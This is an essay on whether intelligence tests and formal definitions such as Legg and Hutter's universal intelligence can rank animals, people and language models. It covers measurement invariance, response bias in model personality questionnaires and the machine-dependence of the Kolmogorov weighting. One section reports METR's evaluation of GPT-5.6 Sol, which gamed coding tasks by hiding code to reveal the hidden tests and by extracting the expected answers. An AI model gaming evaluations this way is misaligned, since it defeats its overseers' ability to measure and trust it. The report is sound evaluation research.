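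Treating the size of the allowance as the difference in intelligence is clever, since an animal that can learn something only under particular conditions is less flexible than one that learns it anywhere. But psychologists have spent a century designing equipment for rats, so another species may seem to need more allowances only because fewer people have worked out how to test it.

### Abilities fitted to a way of life

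Other researchers doubt that animals have a general ability that can be compared across species. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Lockard wrote that what people used to call animal intelligence is a collection of special abilities, each evolved to solve a problem in the species' surroundings. On this ecological view, the question of whether a songbird is more intelligent than a rat has no general answer, because their abilities evolved to solve different problems.

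Macphail replied that studying animals in their natural surroundings could never establish that they have only special abilities. A species with only special abilities should fail at artificial tasks that none of its ancestors met, yet many species learn such tasks easily. A supporter of Lockard could call this success an accidental by-product of some special ability. But then animals with very different ways of life should have different by-products, and in experiments they tend to learn in similar ways. Macphail also examined the claim that rats avoid places where they have just eaten because their natural food runs out quickly. If so, they should go back to places where they found water, which is more dependable, but thirsty rats move on just as readily.

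These two objections to ranking species conflict. If Macphail is right, vertebrates share a general ability to learn and there is a common scale on which all of them except humans score about the same, whereas Lockard's view implies that no such scale exists. A sceptic can use contextual variables to cast doubt on any particular ranking, but needs something like Lockard's view to show that ranking is impossible in principle, and the evidence for that view is mixed.

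Dowe and Hernández-Orallo try to deal with contextual variables by separating the task from the interface, the way a subject receives the task and gives its answers. The task has to be the same for everyone, while the interface should suit each subject, as long as it doesn't give away part of the solution or hide any information. They mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People thought she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. A universal test would try many interfaces and speeds and keep the subject's best result.

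The best result shows only that the subject can do at least that well, because another interface might suit it better. For the same reason, a failure is never quite conclusive. Trying more interfaces also makes a lucky pass more likely. A subject with a 5 per cent chance of passing by accident has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts. The tester therefore has to repeat the successful version before treating the success as good evidence of an ability.

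### An average over all problems

The third argument would apply even if every interface were perfect. Suppose a predictor sees the first bit of a two-bit sequence (00, 01, 10 or 11) and has to guess the second. It can follow only four fixed rules.

| Rule | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first bit | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |
| Switch to the other bit | wrong | right | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
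| Always say 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Always say 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |

Guessing by tossing a coin also gives two out of four on average. The same is true of longer sequences, where guessing does as well as any other method. Of the 1,024 sequences of ten bits, two begin with nine ones. One ends in 1 and the other in 0, so a predictor that uses the pattern does no better on average than one that ignores it.

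Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best known one, about search, in 1997. A search method looks for the highest value among a finite number of points by checking them one at a time, never checking the same point twice. Averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the points, all such methods do equally well after the same number of checks. The values already found don't help predict the others, because every combination of the remaining values occurs equally often.

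If intelligence is success averaged equally over all problems, then every mind has the same amount of it. We also cannot rank one predictor above another by showing that it does at least as well on every problem and better on some. Under the theorem, all predictors have the same average, so one that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

One could object that equal weights are a strange choice, because almost all long sequences are patternless and an equal average therefore mostly measures success at predicting coin tosses. We could instead give 00 and 11 a weight of 0.4 each, and 01 and 10 a weight of 0.1 each, on the grounds that things often stay as they are. Repeating the first bit then scores highest, at 0.8, while switching scores 0.2 and the other two rules score 0.5 each.

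A sceptic will answer that we put the result in ourselves. If we swap the weights, the switching rule scores 0.8. The word "success" has not changed its meaning, so the weights must be doing the work of defining intelligence. Ordinary test questions depend on a similar choice. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, notes that the series 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10, according to the rule 2k, or with 58, according to a polynomial of the fourth degree. In fact the formula

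2k + c(k - 1)(k - 2)(k - 3)(k - 4)

gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for any value of c, and its fifth number is 10 + 24c. With c = 2 that is 58, and with a suitable c it is any number we like. An examiner who marks only 10 as correct has decided in favour of simple rules.

The sceptic is right that the definition depends on the weights, but this makes it arbitrary only if there is no good reason to prefer some weights to others. The weights could be based on the world the subject lives in, but they would then differ between a goldfish and a chess program, and Lockard's objection would apply to the mathematical definition too. Legg and Hutter instead weight problems by their simplicity, which gives every subject the same weights, but this choice needs its own defence.

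### Comparing narrower abilities

A tester could avoid much of the trouble with the word "general" by comparing minds on one ability at a time. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommend defining each ability as a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and only then looking for interfaces for presenting them. Researchers already do this with patterns of sounds, testing which types several species can recognise. To predict the next sound in ABABAB, a listener needs to remember only the last one, but in a pattern like AAABBB, where the number of Bs must match the number of As, the listener has to keep some kind of count. Researchers have also given children and chimpanzees the same battery of tasks.

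Memory span, the length of the longest list a subject can repeat correctly, does fairly well against all three arguments. It doesn't depend on correlations, because a person who can repeat seven digits has a span of seven even if nobody else takes the test. The no-free-lunch theorem has little force, since lists of random digits have no pattern to discover and the tester can use all the lists equally. Contextual variables are still a problem, because a failure may only mean that the subject didn't hear the list. But the tester can at least report a minimum, the length of the longest list the subject has repeated reliably.

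A program that repeats a million digits has a far greater digit span than any person, but this doesn't show that it has a better working memory. Psychologists use that term for holding information in mind while doing something with it, and they value measures of working memory partly because people who score well on them also tend to reason well. The comparison of spans is sound because it is limited to span and doesn't extend to the program's other abilities. A tester who wants to know whether the program can use what it stores needs a different task, such as repeating the list backwards or adding up every third digit, and the program may well fail it.

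Sequence induction, which the C-test measures, is a harder case. It is narrower than intelligence, but the two-bit example was itself a test of induction, so the tester still needs a reason to weight some patterns more than others. Two testers can agree about a subject's span but disagree about its ability at induction because one includes more alternating series and the other more repeating ones.

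A profile of narrow abilities will often leave two minds unranked. Besold and colleagues ask whether a system that excels in a few fields but can't cope with others is more powerful than one that is average in all of them, and they leave the question open. A tester who uses a profile doesn't have to answer it. If one subject does at least as well as another on every ability tested and better on some, the tester can rank it higher on those abilities without weighting them. If each subject is better at something, the tester can report what each does better, but picking a single winner requires deciding how much each ability is worth.

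## Does a test keep its meaning outside the group it was validated on?

Comparing two minds on even one narrow ability assumes that the test measures that ability in both. Researchers have checked this assumption on groups less and less like the people a test was made for: later generations of the same population, chimpanzees, and language models.

### People tested decades apart

During the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Later generations clearly found the test items easier, but it is less clear that they had more of the ability the items were meant to measure.

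In 2004 the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues re-analysed five sets of scores from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, each from groups who had taken the same test years or decades apart. They checked whether the tests had measurement invariance, meaning that people of equal ability could expect equal scores whichever generation they belonged to.

If a test is invariant and measures one ability, a rise in that ability should raise the average on each subtest in proportion to its loading. If three subtests have loadings of .8, .6 and .5, and average ability rises by half a standard deviation, the subtest averages should rise by .40, .30 and .25. If they rise by .10, .30 and .70 instead, ability would need to have risen by about .13 to explain the first result, .50 to explain the second and 1.40 to explain the third. No single rise in ability fits all three, so something else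 must have changed the scores.

Wicherts and his colleagues found that measurement invariance did not hold between the generations, and concluded that the score gains were not simply gains in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. This kind of analysis can show that a subtest has become easier than a change in ability would explain, but not why. For example, schools may have taught similar puzzles, or people may have become more willing to guess.

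A test can therefore mean different things for grandparents and grandchildren who live in the same country and speak the same language. We can't assume that it will work on a machine, though this doesn't prove that it will fail.

### Children and chimpanzees

Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same fifteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and in 2010 they compared how each species' abilities were organised. Some tasks were about objects, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze.

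Children and chimpanzees had a similar factor for spatial tasks. The remaining tasks formed two factors in the children, one for dealing with objects and one for dealing with others, but only one factor in the chimpanzees. The test therefore failed at the configural level, the weakest level of invariance, which requires tasks to group into factors the same way in both species. A tester can still report which species solved more of the social tasks, but can't describe the gap as a difference in the amount of one social ability, because the chimpanzees' scores gave no sign of a separate social ability.

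This is only moderately strong evidence about chimpanzee minds. With about 105 subjects, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about .1, so some of the difference in structure could be due to chance. A human tester gave the social tasks to both species, and following a human's gaze is probably a different problem for a chimpanzee than for a child. The chimpanzees also varied more in age than the children, who were all about the same age. If older chimpanzees do better at everything, age will make their abilities correlate, and two factors may look like one unless the analyst controls for age.

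*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites studies that found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. A general factor in deer means that if a deer does well at one task, it tends to do well at others, but a deer's score and a person's score may still measure different things.

### Personality questionnaires in language models

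Much of the research on whether human tests work for language models has used personality questionnaires, in which respondents rate how far they agree with statements about themselves. These questionnaires usually measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item questionnaire of this type to GPT-4 a hundred times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. One item, which should reflect openness, asks whether the respondent is inventive. In people it had a loading of .60 on that factor, so openness accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the answers (.60²). In GPT-4 the loading was .25, so openness accounted for about 6 per cent, and the item had almost the same loading on neuroticism. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out eighteen other items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of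 them every time.

A hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people, so the low loading may only reflect random variation in GPT-4's answers. Sühr and colleagues also told the model to answer as different characters, which creates more variety. They again found no invariance, but this result may depend on the characters.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided this difficulty by testing 56 different models and treating each as one respondent. Their method relies on the fact that many questionnaires ask about the same trait in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, so that item is forward-keyed. Agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it, so that item is reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues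 describe an answer x as

x = m + k(θ - m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and -1 for a reverse-keyed one. The last quantity, b, is response bias, a tendency to choose higher or lower answers whatever the statement is.

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person with θ = 4 and no bias will answer 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A model with θ = 3 and b = 1 will answer 4 to both. If the questionnaire had only forward-keyed items, the two would get the same score, even though the model is at the midpoint for neuroticism and scores higher only because of its bias toward high answers.

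Each respondent has an average answer to the forward-keyed items and an average answer to the reverse-keyed items. Across all respondents, the covariance of these two averages is the variance of the bias b minus the variance of the trait θ. The correlation will be negative if people differ mainly in the trait, because those who give high answers to one set will give low answers to the other, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same 300 items.

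| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | -.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | -.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | -.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | -.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | -.82 | +.68 |

If ρ is the correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents, which is between 9 and 16 per cent in people and between 81 and 90 per cent in models. Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation. The correlations also barely changed when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items without a negation, so the problem was not that models misread words such as "not".

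A positive correlation could also arise if the models all had the same personality (the same θ), because even a slight bias would then account for all the remaining differences. But the models' biases were substantial. Across the questionnaires and tasks with enough items of both types, the mean absolute bias, where 0 means no bias, averaged 0.09 for people, 0.48 for models with publicly available weights, and 0.23 for the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

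The newer and larger systems are therefore closer to people. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the typical proprietary model was no more biased than the typical person. Ten models are too few to show whether the problem is disappearing. Among the other models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), size made little difference.

### High reliability without a trait

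Response bias can make a bad test look good. Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently its items vary together. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r, it is

α = k·r/(1 + (k - 1)·r)

Meyer and colleagues found an average correlation of .61 among models on questionnaires and tasks with few or no reverse-keyed items. Ten items with that average correlation would give an alpha of .94, which most psychologists would call excellent. On instruments with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was close to zero. Across all 29 instruments, which measured personality and attitudes to risk, apparent consistency fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of -.95 in models and -.41 in people.

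Some of the instruments were tasks rather than questionnaires, such as choosing between a safe and a risky lottery. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers B whatever it offers will appear consistently risk-seeking. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in these tasks, so replacing questionnaires with choice tasks doesn't by itself solve the problem.

A biased respondent can also get an ordinary score. Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a five-point questionnaire where half the items are reverse-keyed. The reverse-keyed answers become 2 in scoring, so the average is 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that average scores in one human sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so a researcher could easily report that this model has a human-like personality. The model would have got the same score on any trait, whatever the statements said.

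### Attitudes and behaviour

A questionnaire could still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 17 models and three established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. They paired each questionnaire with a task that people might give a chatbot. The models wrote reference letters for men and women (sexism), recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to an American city (racism), and gave advice on everyday dilemmas (moral values).

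The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as theory predicts. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of .47), and two correlations between sexism and moral values also fit the theory (.43 and -.37). But with only 17 models, none of these can be distinguished from zero by the usual two-sided test, which requires a correlation of nearly .5. Even if the correlations are real, they could arise because each model answers different questionnaires in a similar way.

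The scores had at best a weak positive correlation with behaviour on the tasks, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity to describe female candidates, a stereotype that can count against them in hiring. Within model families, larger models tended to score better on the racism questionnaire but steer Black and white users towards more unequal neighbourhoods.

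Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a letter does not. This seems plausible, and the questionnaire would then measure how well a model recognises a sensitive question. There is also some doubt about the tasks, because the study used one for each attitude and judged the letters by counting words from a list. If that count is a poor measure of sexism, even a good questionnaire would fail to predict it.

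*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study that compared language models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text answers about concrete situations. The typical correlation within a model was only .04. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves differed from their behaviour even when the questionnaire was written for language models. Removing items about parties and feelings is evidently not enough to make a questionnaire valid for these models if their self-descriptions are a poor guide to their behaviour.

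### Studies that found the tests valid

Some researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon to 248 people and to four older models, running each model 500 times. It measured whether respondents found the recommendations useful, found them easy to use, and intended to keep buying. A well-established theory holds that the first two influence the third.

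Most of the predictions held. Every item had a loading above the usual minimum of .50 in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and only one item fell below it in LLaMA-2. The loadings for GPT-4o, from .86 to .94, were close to those for people, from .78 to .93. The two attitudes were positively related to buying intentions in all four models. They accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's intentions, compared with 60 per cent in people's.

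Yet all thirteen items were forward-keyed, so a tendency to give high or low answers would also have produced high loadings. The way Li and colleagues got the models' answers to vary makes this more likely. They began each run with a random answer to a random question, then asked the remaining questions one at a time, with the earlier questions and answers visible to the model. A random answer of 7 may well have led the model to keep giving high answers, and a 1 to keep giving low ones. Over 500 runs, this would make every item correlate with every other, even if the model had no attitude to Amazon. Reversing half the items would show how much of the result remains.

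The models also differed from people in a way that did not count against them in the tests of validity. In people, ease of use had about three times as much influence on buying intentions as usefulness, with coefficients of .65 and .22. In every model, usefulness had more influence than ease of use, with coefficients of .46 and .30 in GPT-4o. Li and colleagues counted this as agreement because all the coefficients were positive and statistically significant. The difference doesn't refute invariance, which allows the relations between attitudes to differ between groups. But a shop that used GPT-4o to predict its customers' behaviour would spend money on making products more useful when making them easier to use would influence customers more.

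*MindShift* (2025) gives a somewhat better argument for transfer. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical questionnaire with built-in checks for careless or one-sided answering. One check flagged Falcon-7B Instruct for answering "true" to 96 per cent of the statements, and others flagged models whose answers were inconsistent. Most models had an alpha of around .8, similar to people's. *MindShift* concludes that the MMPI is valid for language models. The checks are an advantage over a questionnaire that has none, but a model can pass them by answering consistently, and this doesn't show that a scale for depression measures depression in it.

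### Ability tests are a different case

None of this shows that intelligence tests fail on language models. Subjects describe themselves in a personality questionnaire, and no answer is wrong, but an ability test gives them problems to solve, and a tendency to agree doesn't help anyone continue a number series. Bias towards one option usually lowers a score. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which an older model, LLaMA-30B, chose A on 35 per cent of a balanced set of four-option questions and D on 16 per cent. It would lose marks when the right answer was D and gain some by luck when it was A, so testers should vary the position of the right answers.

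Ability tests can also go wrong when a right answer depends on features of an item that hardly matter to people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes tests of whether GPT-4 understands that someone can hold a false belief. In the standard version, a person puts an object somewhere and leaves, the object is moved while they are away, and the subject has to work out where the person will look for it. One study reported that GPT-4 did about as well on such tasks as a six-year-old. In another, its accuracy on one version fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when the object was *on* a box rather than *in* it. A child who understood the first story would be unlikely to fail the second every time. GPT-4 is an early model, and its successors may not make this mistake.

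Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines. He raises the familiar worry that models have trained on similar tests, and also claims that training destroys the correlations that make a test informative about people. For instance, children with larger vocabularies tend to reason better, partly because bright children pick up more words, whereas a developer decides how much text to train a model on.

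Roitblat gives no data for this prediction. If he is right, models that know more should not reliably reason better, and their scores on different ability tests should correlate only weakly.

### A general factor among models

Language models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. Ilić and Gignac found that the scores of 591 models on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge were positively correlated, and that a general factor accounted for much of the variation, as in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports an average correlation of .82 among eight benchmarks, compared with the .45 to .50 typical of human mental tests. On five of those benchmarks, taken by 19 models, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people.

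The size of a general factor depends on how different the subjects are, so a large one among language models doesn't show that models have more general intelligence than people, or more of the human kind. If psychologists tested two-year-olds and eighteen-year-olds together, age would explain nearly all the differences, and the general factor would be enormous. Collections of language models include both tiny and huge ones, and Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns.

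A standard formula shows how much could depend on scale. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of s with the amount of computing used in training, the correlation that remains among models with equal computing is

(r - s²)/(1 - s²)

With r = .82 and s = .8, the remaining correlation is .50, about the same as in people. With s = .9, it is only .05. A small increase in how closely benchmark scores follow computing can therefore remove almost all of the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the linear trend over time, and all the correlations stayed positive. This rules out the simple explanation that later models are better at everything. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, so removing the effect of time doesn't remove the effect of scale.

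The number of models doesn't settle the question either. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 and tried to remove near-duplicates, eventually by comparing the models' names and parameter counts. They got very similar results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591, so the factor doesn't depend on counting near-copies. But models with different names could still share ancestry or training text, which could raise all the scores together.

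A factor explained by scale can still reflect a real ability. An eighteen-year-old reasons better than a two-year-old, even though age accounts for the difference. Similarly, more computing may give a model abilities that it can use on many problems. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired from the training material. One could try to find out by training models of different sizes on the same text and testing them on problems unlike anything in it. The factor would look more like intelligence if the larger models were as far ahead on these problems as on familiar ones, and more like achievement if their lead disappeared.

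The structure below the general factor also differs somewhat from the human one. Ilić and Gignac chose their tests to represent four abilities from the theory of human intelligence, but specialised knowledge and reading merged into one factor in the models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that the general factor was much more closely related to benchmarks of difficult knowledge and reasoning than to a test of writing short programs. Neither analysis included people taking the same items, so the results show that abilities are correlated in models, but not that a given score means the same in a model as in a person.

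### A subject that works on the scoring

Every ability test assumes that the subject is trying to solve the items. An examiner in the room can usually check this when the subject is a person. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to drop the assumption in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests its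 final answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model finishes a task by permitted means, but may understate its skill, because a model that cheats might also have been able to work out the answer. Counting it as success measures the ability to get a pass from the scoring program, which isn't what the human working times refer to. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed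 all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. Cronbach and Meehl thought a psychologist should treat a strange score the same way, by asking whether it fits everything else known about the subject. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two models of equal skill could get different time horizons because one is more inclined to look for loopholes under a particular set of instructions.

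This failure is unrelated to language or culture, and better items might not fix it. A more capable subject may find more ways to get around a test, so the problem could be worst for the models that people most want to measure.

### What would show that a test does transfer

Lin requires at least scalar invariance, meaning equal loadings and constants, before the scores of people and language models can be compared directly. When answers are on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", people and models must also move from one answer to the next at the same level of the construct.

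To check whether an ability test transfers from people to models, researchers could give several hundred new items to a large sample of people and to as many independently trained models as they can find. They would then estimate each item's difficulty and slope separately for the two groups. If the test transfers, items that are hard for people will be hard for models by about the same margin, and rewording an item or changing the position of the right answer will have little effect in either group. Finding a general factor in both groups would not be enough to show that the test transfers, because the same tests can correlate in two groups for different reasons.

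This comparison of items still can't detect an advantage that models have equally on every item, such as practice on that type of question. Researchers would therefore also need to check what the scores predict. Suppose people who get 20 out of 30 on a reasoning test go on to solve 60 per cent of a set of unfamiliar problems in a different format. If models that get 20 also solve about 60 per cent, and the match holds at other scores, there is good reason to interpret the scores the same way for both. If those models solve only 30 per cent, interpreting their score as if it were a person's would overstate what they can do. Researchers could work out a separate conversion to predict models' performance from their scores, but that would be a new validation of the test, not evidence that its human meaning carries over.

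Researchers must test the claim on problems where it could fail. Sühr and colleagues take this requirement from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories to be put in grave danger of refutation. Another benchmark with similar questions would be too easy a test, because practice on one would help with the other. Researchers should choose the problems and the acceptable margin before they see any results. They should also check the records of successful attempts for cheating.

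A test that falls short of this may still rank the members of one group correctly. Didenko and colleagues designed a test of cultural values and gave it to twenty models. Changing the topic or the model's assigned role could shift scores by more than a fifth of the scale, yet the models stayed in broadly the same order. Sühr and colleagues describe how researchers rebuilt two image-recognition benchmarks with new pictures. The programs' accuracy changed, but their ranking did not. However, such rankings are mainly stable among systems that have learned from the same data, and people and language models learn from different data.

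## Does a mathematical definition give one scale?

A test may lose its meaning between one population and another. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is defined without reference to a population. It is a weighted average of how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could run, so an agent's score doesn't depend on how any other agent performs. For these scores to form a common scale, they must also put agents in the same order whoever calculates them.

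### The formula, piece by piece

The formula starts from V(π, μ), the total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate this with a robot that faces the chimpanzee's task, pressing whichever of three buttons matches the ball's cell. A correct first press earns 1/2, a correct second press 1/4, a correct third press 1/8, and so on. This robot always presses the first button, so it is right a third of the time, and its expected total reward is

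V = 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/3

The rewards shrink because the ranking of two agents can otherwise depend on how much the future counts. *Universal Intelligence* compares an agent that soon gets 0.9 in every round with an explorer that averages only 0.2 for 80 rounds but then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the explorer has 36 points and its rival about 90. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer has 936 and its rival about 900. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, not a different one for every discount rate, so they admitted only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V therefore always lies between 0 and 1, and the timing of the rewards is part of each environment.

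They included every such environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit in its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes it. The sum over all environments is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

If the ball environment takes 20 bits to describe, its weight is about one in a million, so the robot's third of a point there adds about 0.0000003 to its Υ.

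The weights favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Such an agent can still fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a player gets a ten-dollar note for each "yes" and nothing for each "no". By the thirteenth round any sensible player answers "yes", but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say "no" and survive. Averaging over many environments keeps the effect of such luck small.

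The formula ranks simple programs much as one would expect. A program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation does better than a random agent almost everywhere. It also ranks above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one complex environment and is useless in nearly all others. But it fails when rewarded for doing the opposite of its last action, because it keeps no record of what that was. A program with a longer memory succeeds there, but still does badly on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting. A program that plans two steps ahead will climb to get the larger reward.

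AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(-K), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on the scale, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

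### The same agents on two machines

K also depends on the reference machine, the computer on which the programs run. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that two machines may give the largest weights (0.5, 0.25 and so on) to quite different environments. If agent A is excellent in a maze and poor at a card game, and agent B is the other way round, the choice of machine can determine which agent scores higher.

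| | Maze | Card game | Υ if the maze weighs 0.5 and the game 0.25 | Υ if the maze weighs 0.25 and the game 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

The same two agents can rank differently depending on the machine used to describe the tasks. A is more intelligent if the machine describes the maze in one bit and the card game in two, and B is more intelligent if those lengths are swapped.

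Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually answer worries about the machine with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every object x. The proof is short. Because V is universal, some program makes it imitate U. If we put that program in front of the shortest program for x on U, V will produce x. So K_V(x) exceeds K_U(x) by at most the length of the imitation program. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the longer of the two imitation programs.

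This is a strong guarantee for many purposes. If a string has a complexity of a million bits and c is 1,000, changing the machine changes the complexity by at most 0.1 per cent. The theorem also limits the effect on prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor based on Solomonoff's theory makes at most a constant number of extra mistakes when the machine changes, and these soon hardly matter in an endless series.

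In Υ, however, K is in the exponent, so a change of c bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 2^c, which is 1,024 when c is 10. The theorem therefore guarantees the order of two agents only if one scores more than 2^(2c) times as much as the other, since the higher score could fall by a factor of 2^c while the lower one rises by the same factor. In the example, the complexities change by one bit, so A would need more than four times B's score to guarantee its lead, but it has only 1.3 times as much.

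A lead that large is hardly ever possible. Leike and Hutter mention that one can choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. No agent can reach 1, so none can score twice as much as the random one. Even if c were only 1, the theorem could not guarantee the order of any two agents that do at least as well as chance.

Legg and Hutter knew that the order could change. In *Universal Intelligence* they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. They also thought that natural choices of machine would have little effect on the order of their simple programs. This is plausible because most of those programs extend the one before and can exploit everything it could. But the agents that people most want to compare, such as a chimpanzee and a language model, are more like A and B.

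### How far a bad machine can distort the score

Leike and Hutter worked out how serious the problem can get. They start from the fact that shrinking all the weights in any permissible set, and giving the freed weight to any one computable environment, produces another permissible set.

Suppose an environment has two buttons. If the agent presses the left one first, it gets the maximum reward forever, and if it presses the right one first, it gets nothing forever. Leike and Hutter call these outcomes heaven and hell. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent that presses left first scores above 0.999, and every agent that presses right first scores below 0.001. The formula still covers infinitely many environments, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first press in this one.

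Someone who knows which button a given AIXI will press first can build the environment so that this button leads to hell. AIXI then scores as close to zero as the builder likes, while other agents score close to 1. This is consistent with AIXI being the most intelligent agent, because it is the most intelligent only on its own machine. *Universal Intelligence* defined the measure for a fixed machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the weights explicitly and shows that getting the highest score is the same as acting optimally on the beliefs those weights express, so each set of weights has its own ideal agent.

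The opposite distortion is also possible, because any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score on some machine. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior, which gives a weight of 1/2 to a trap and ε/2 to an ordinary mixture of environments, where ε is a small number. The trap behaves just like the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it.

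If ε is 0.01, an agent with these weights considers the trap a hundred times as likely as the ordinary mixture. By departing from the policy, it can expect at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01, so it will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It will also never find out that it was wrong, because the trap and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations as long as the agent follows the policy. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, and AIXI follows it although tossing a coin would do better.

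The theorem about prediction has no counterpart for action because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the consequences of what it did.

The result holds only if a computer can follow the policy, the policy's expected reward stays above ε, and the agent values rewards beyond the next one. If the agent values only its next reward, the threat of hell has no effect, and AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences.

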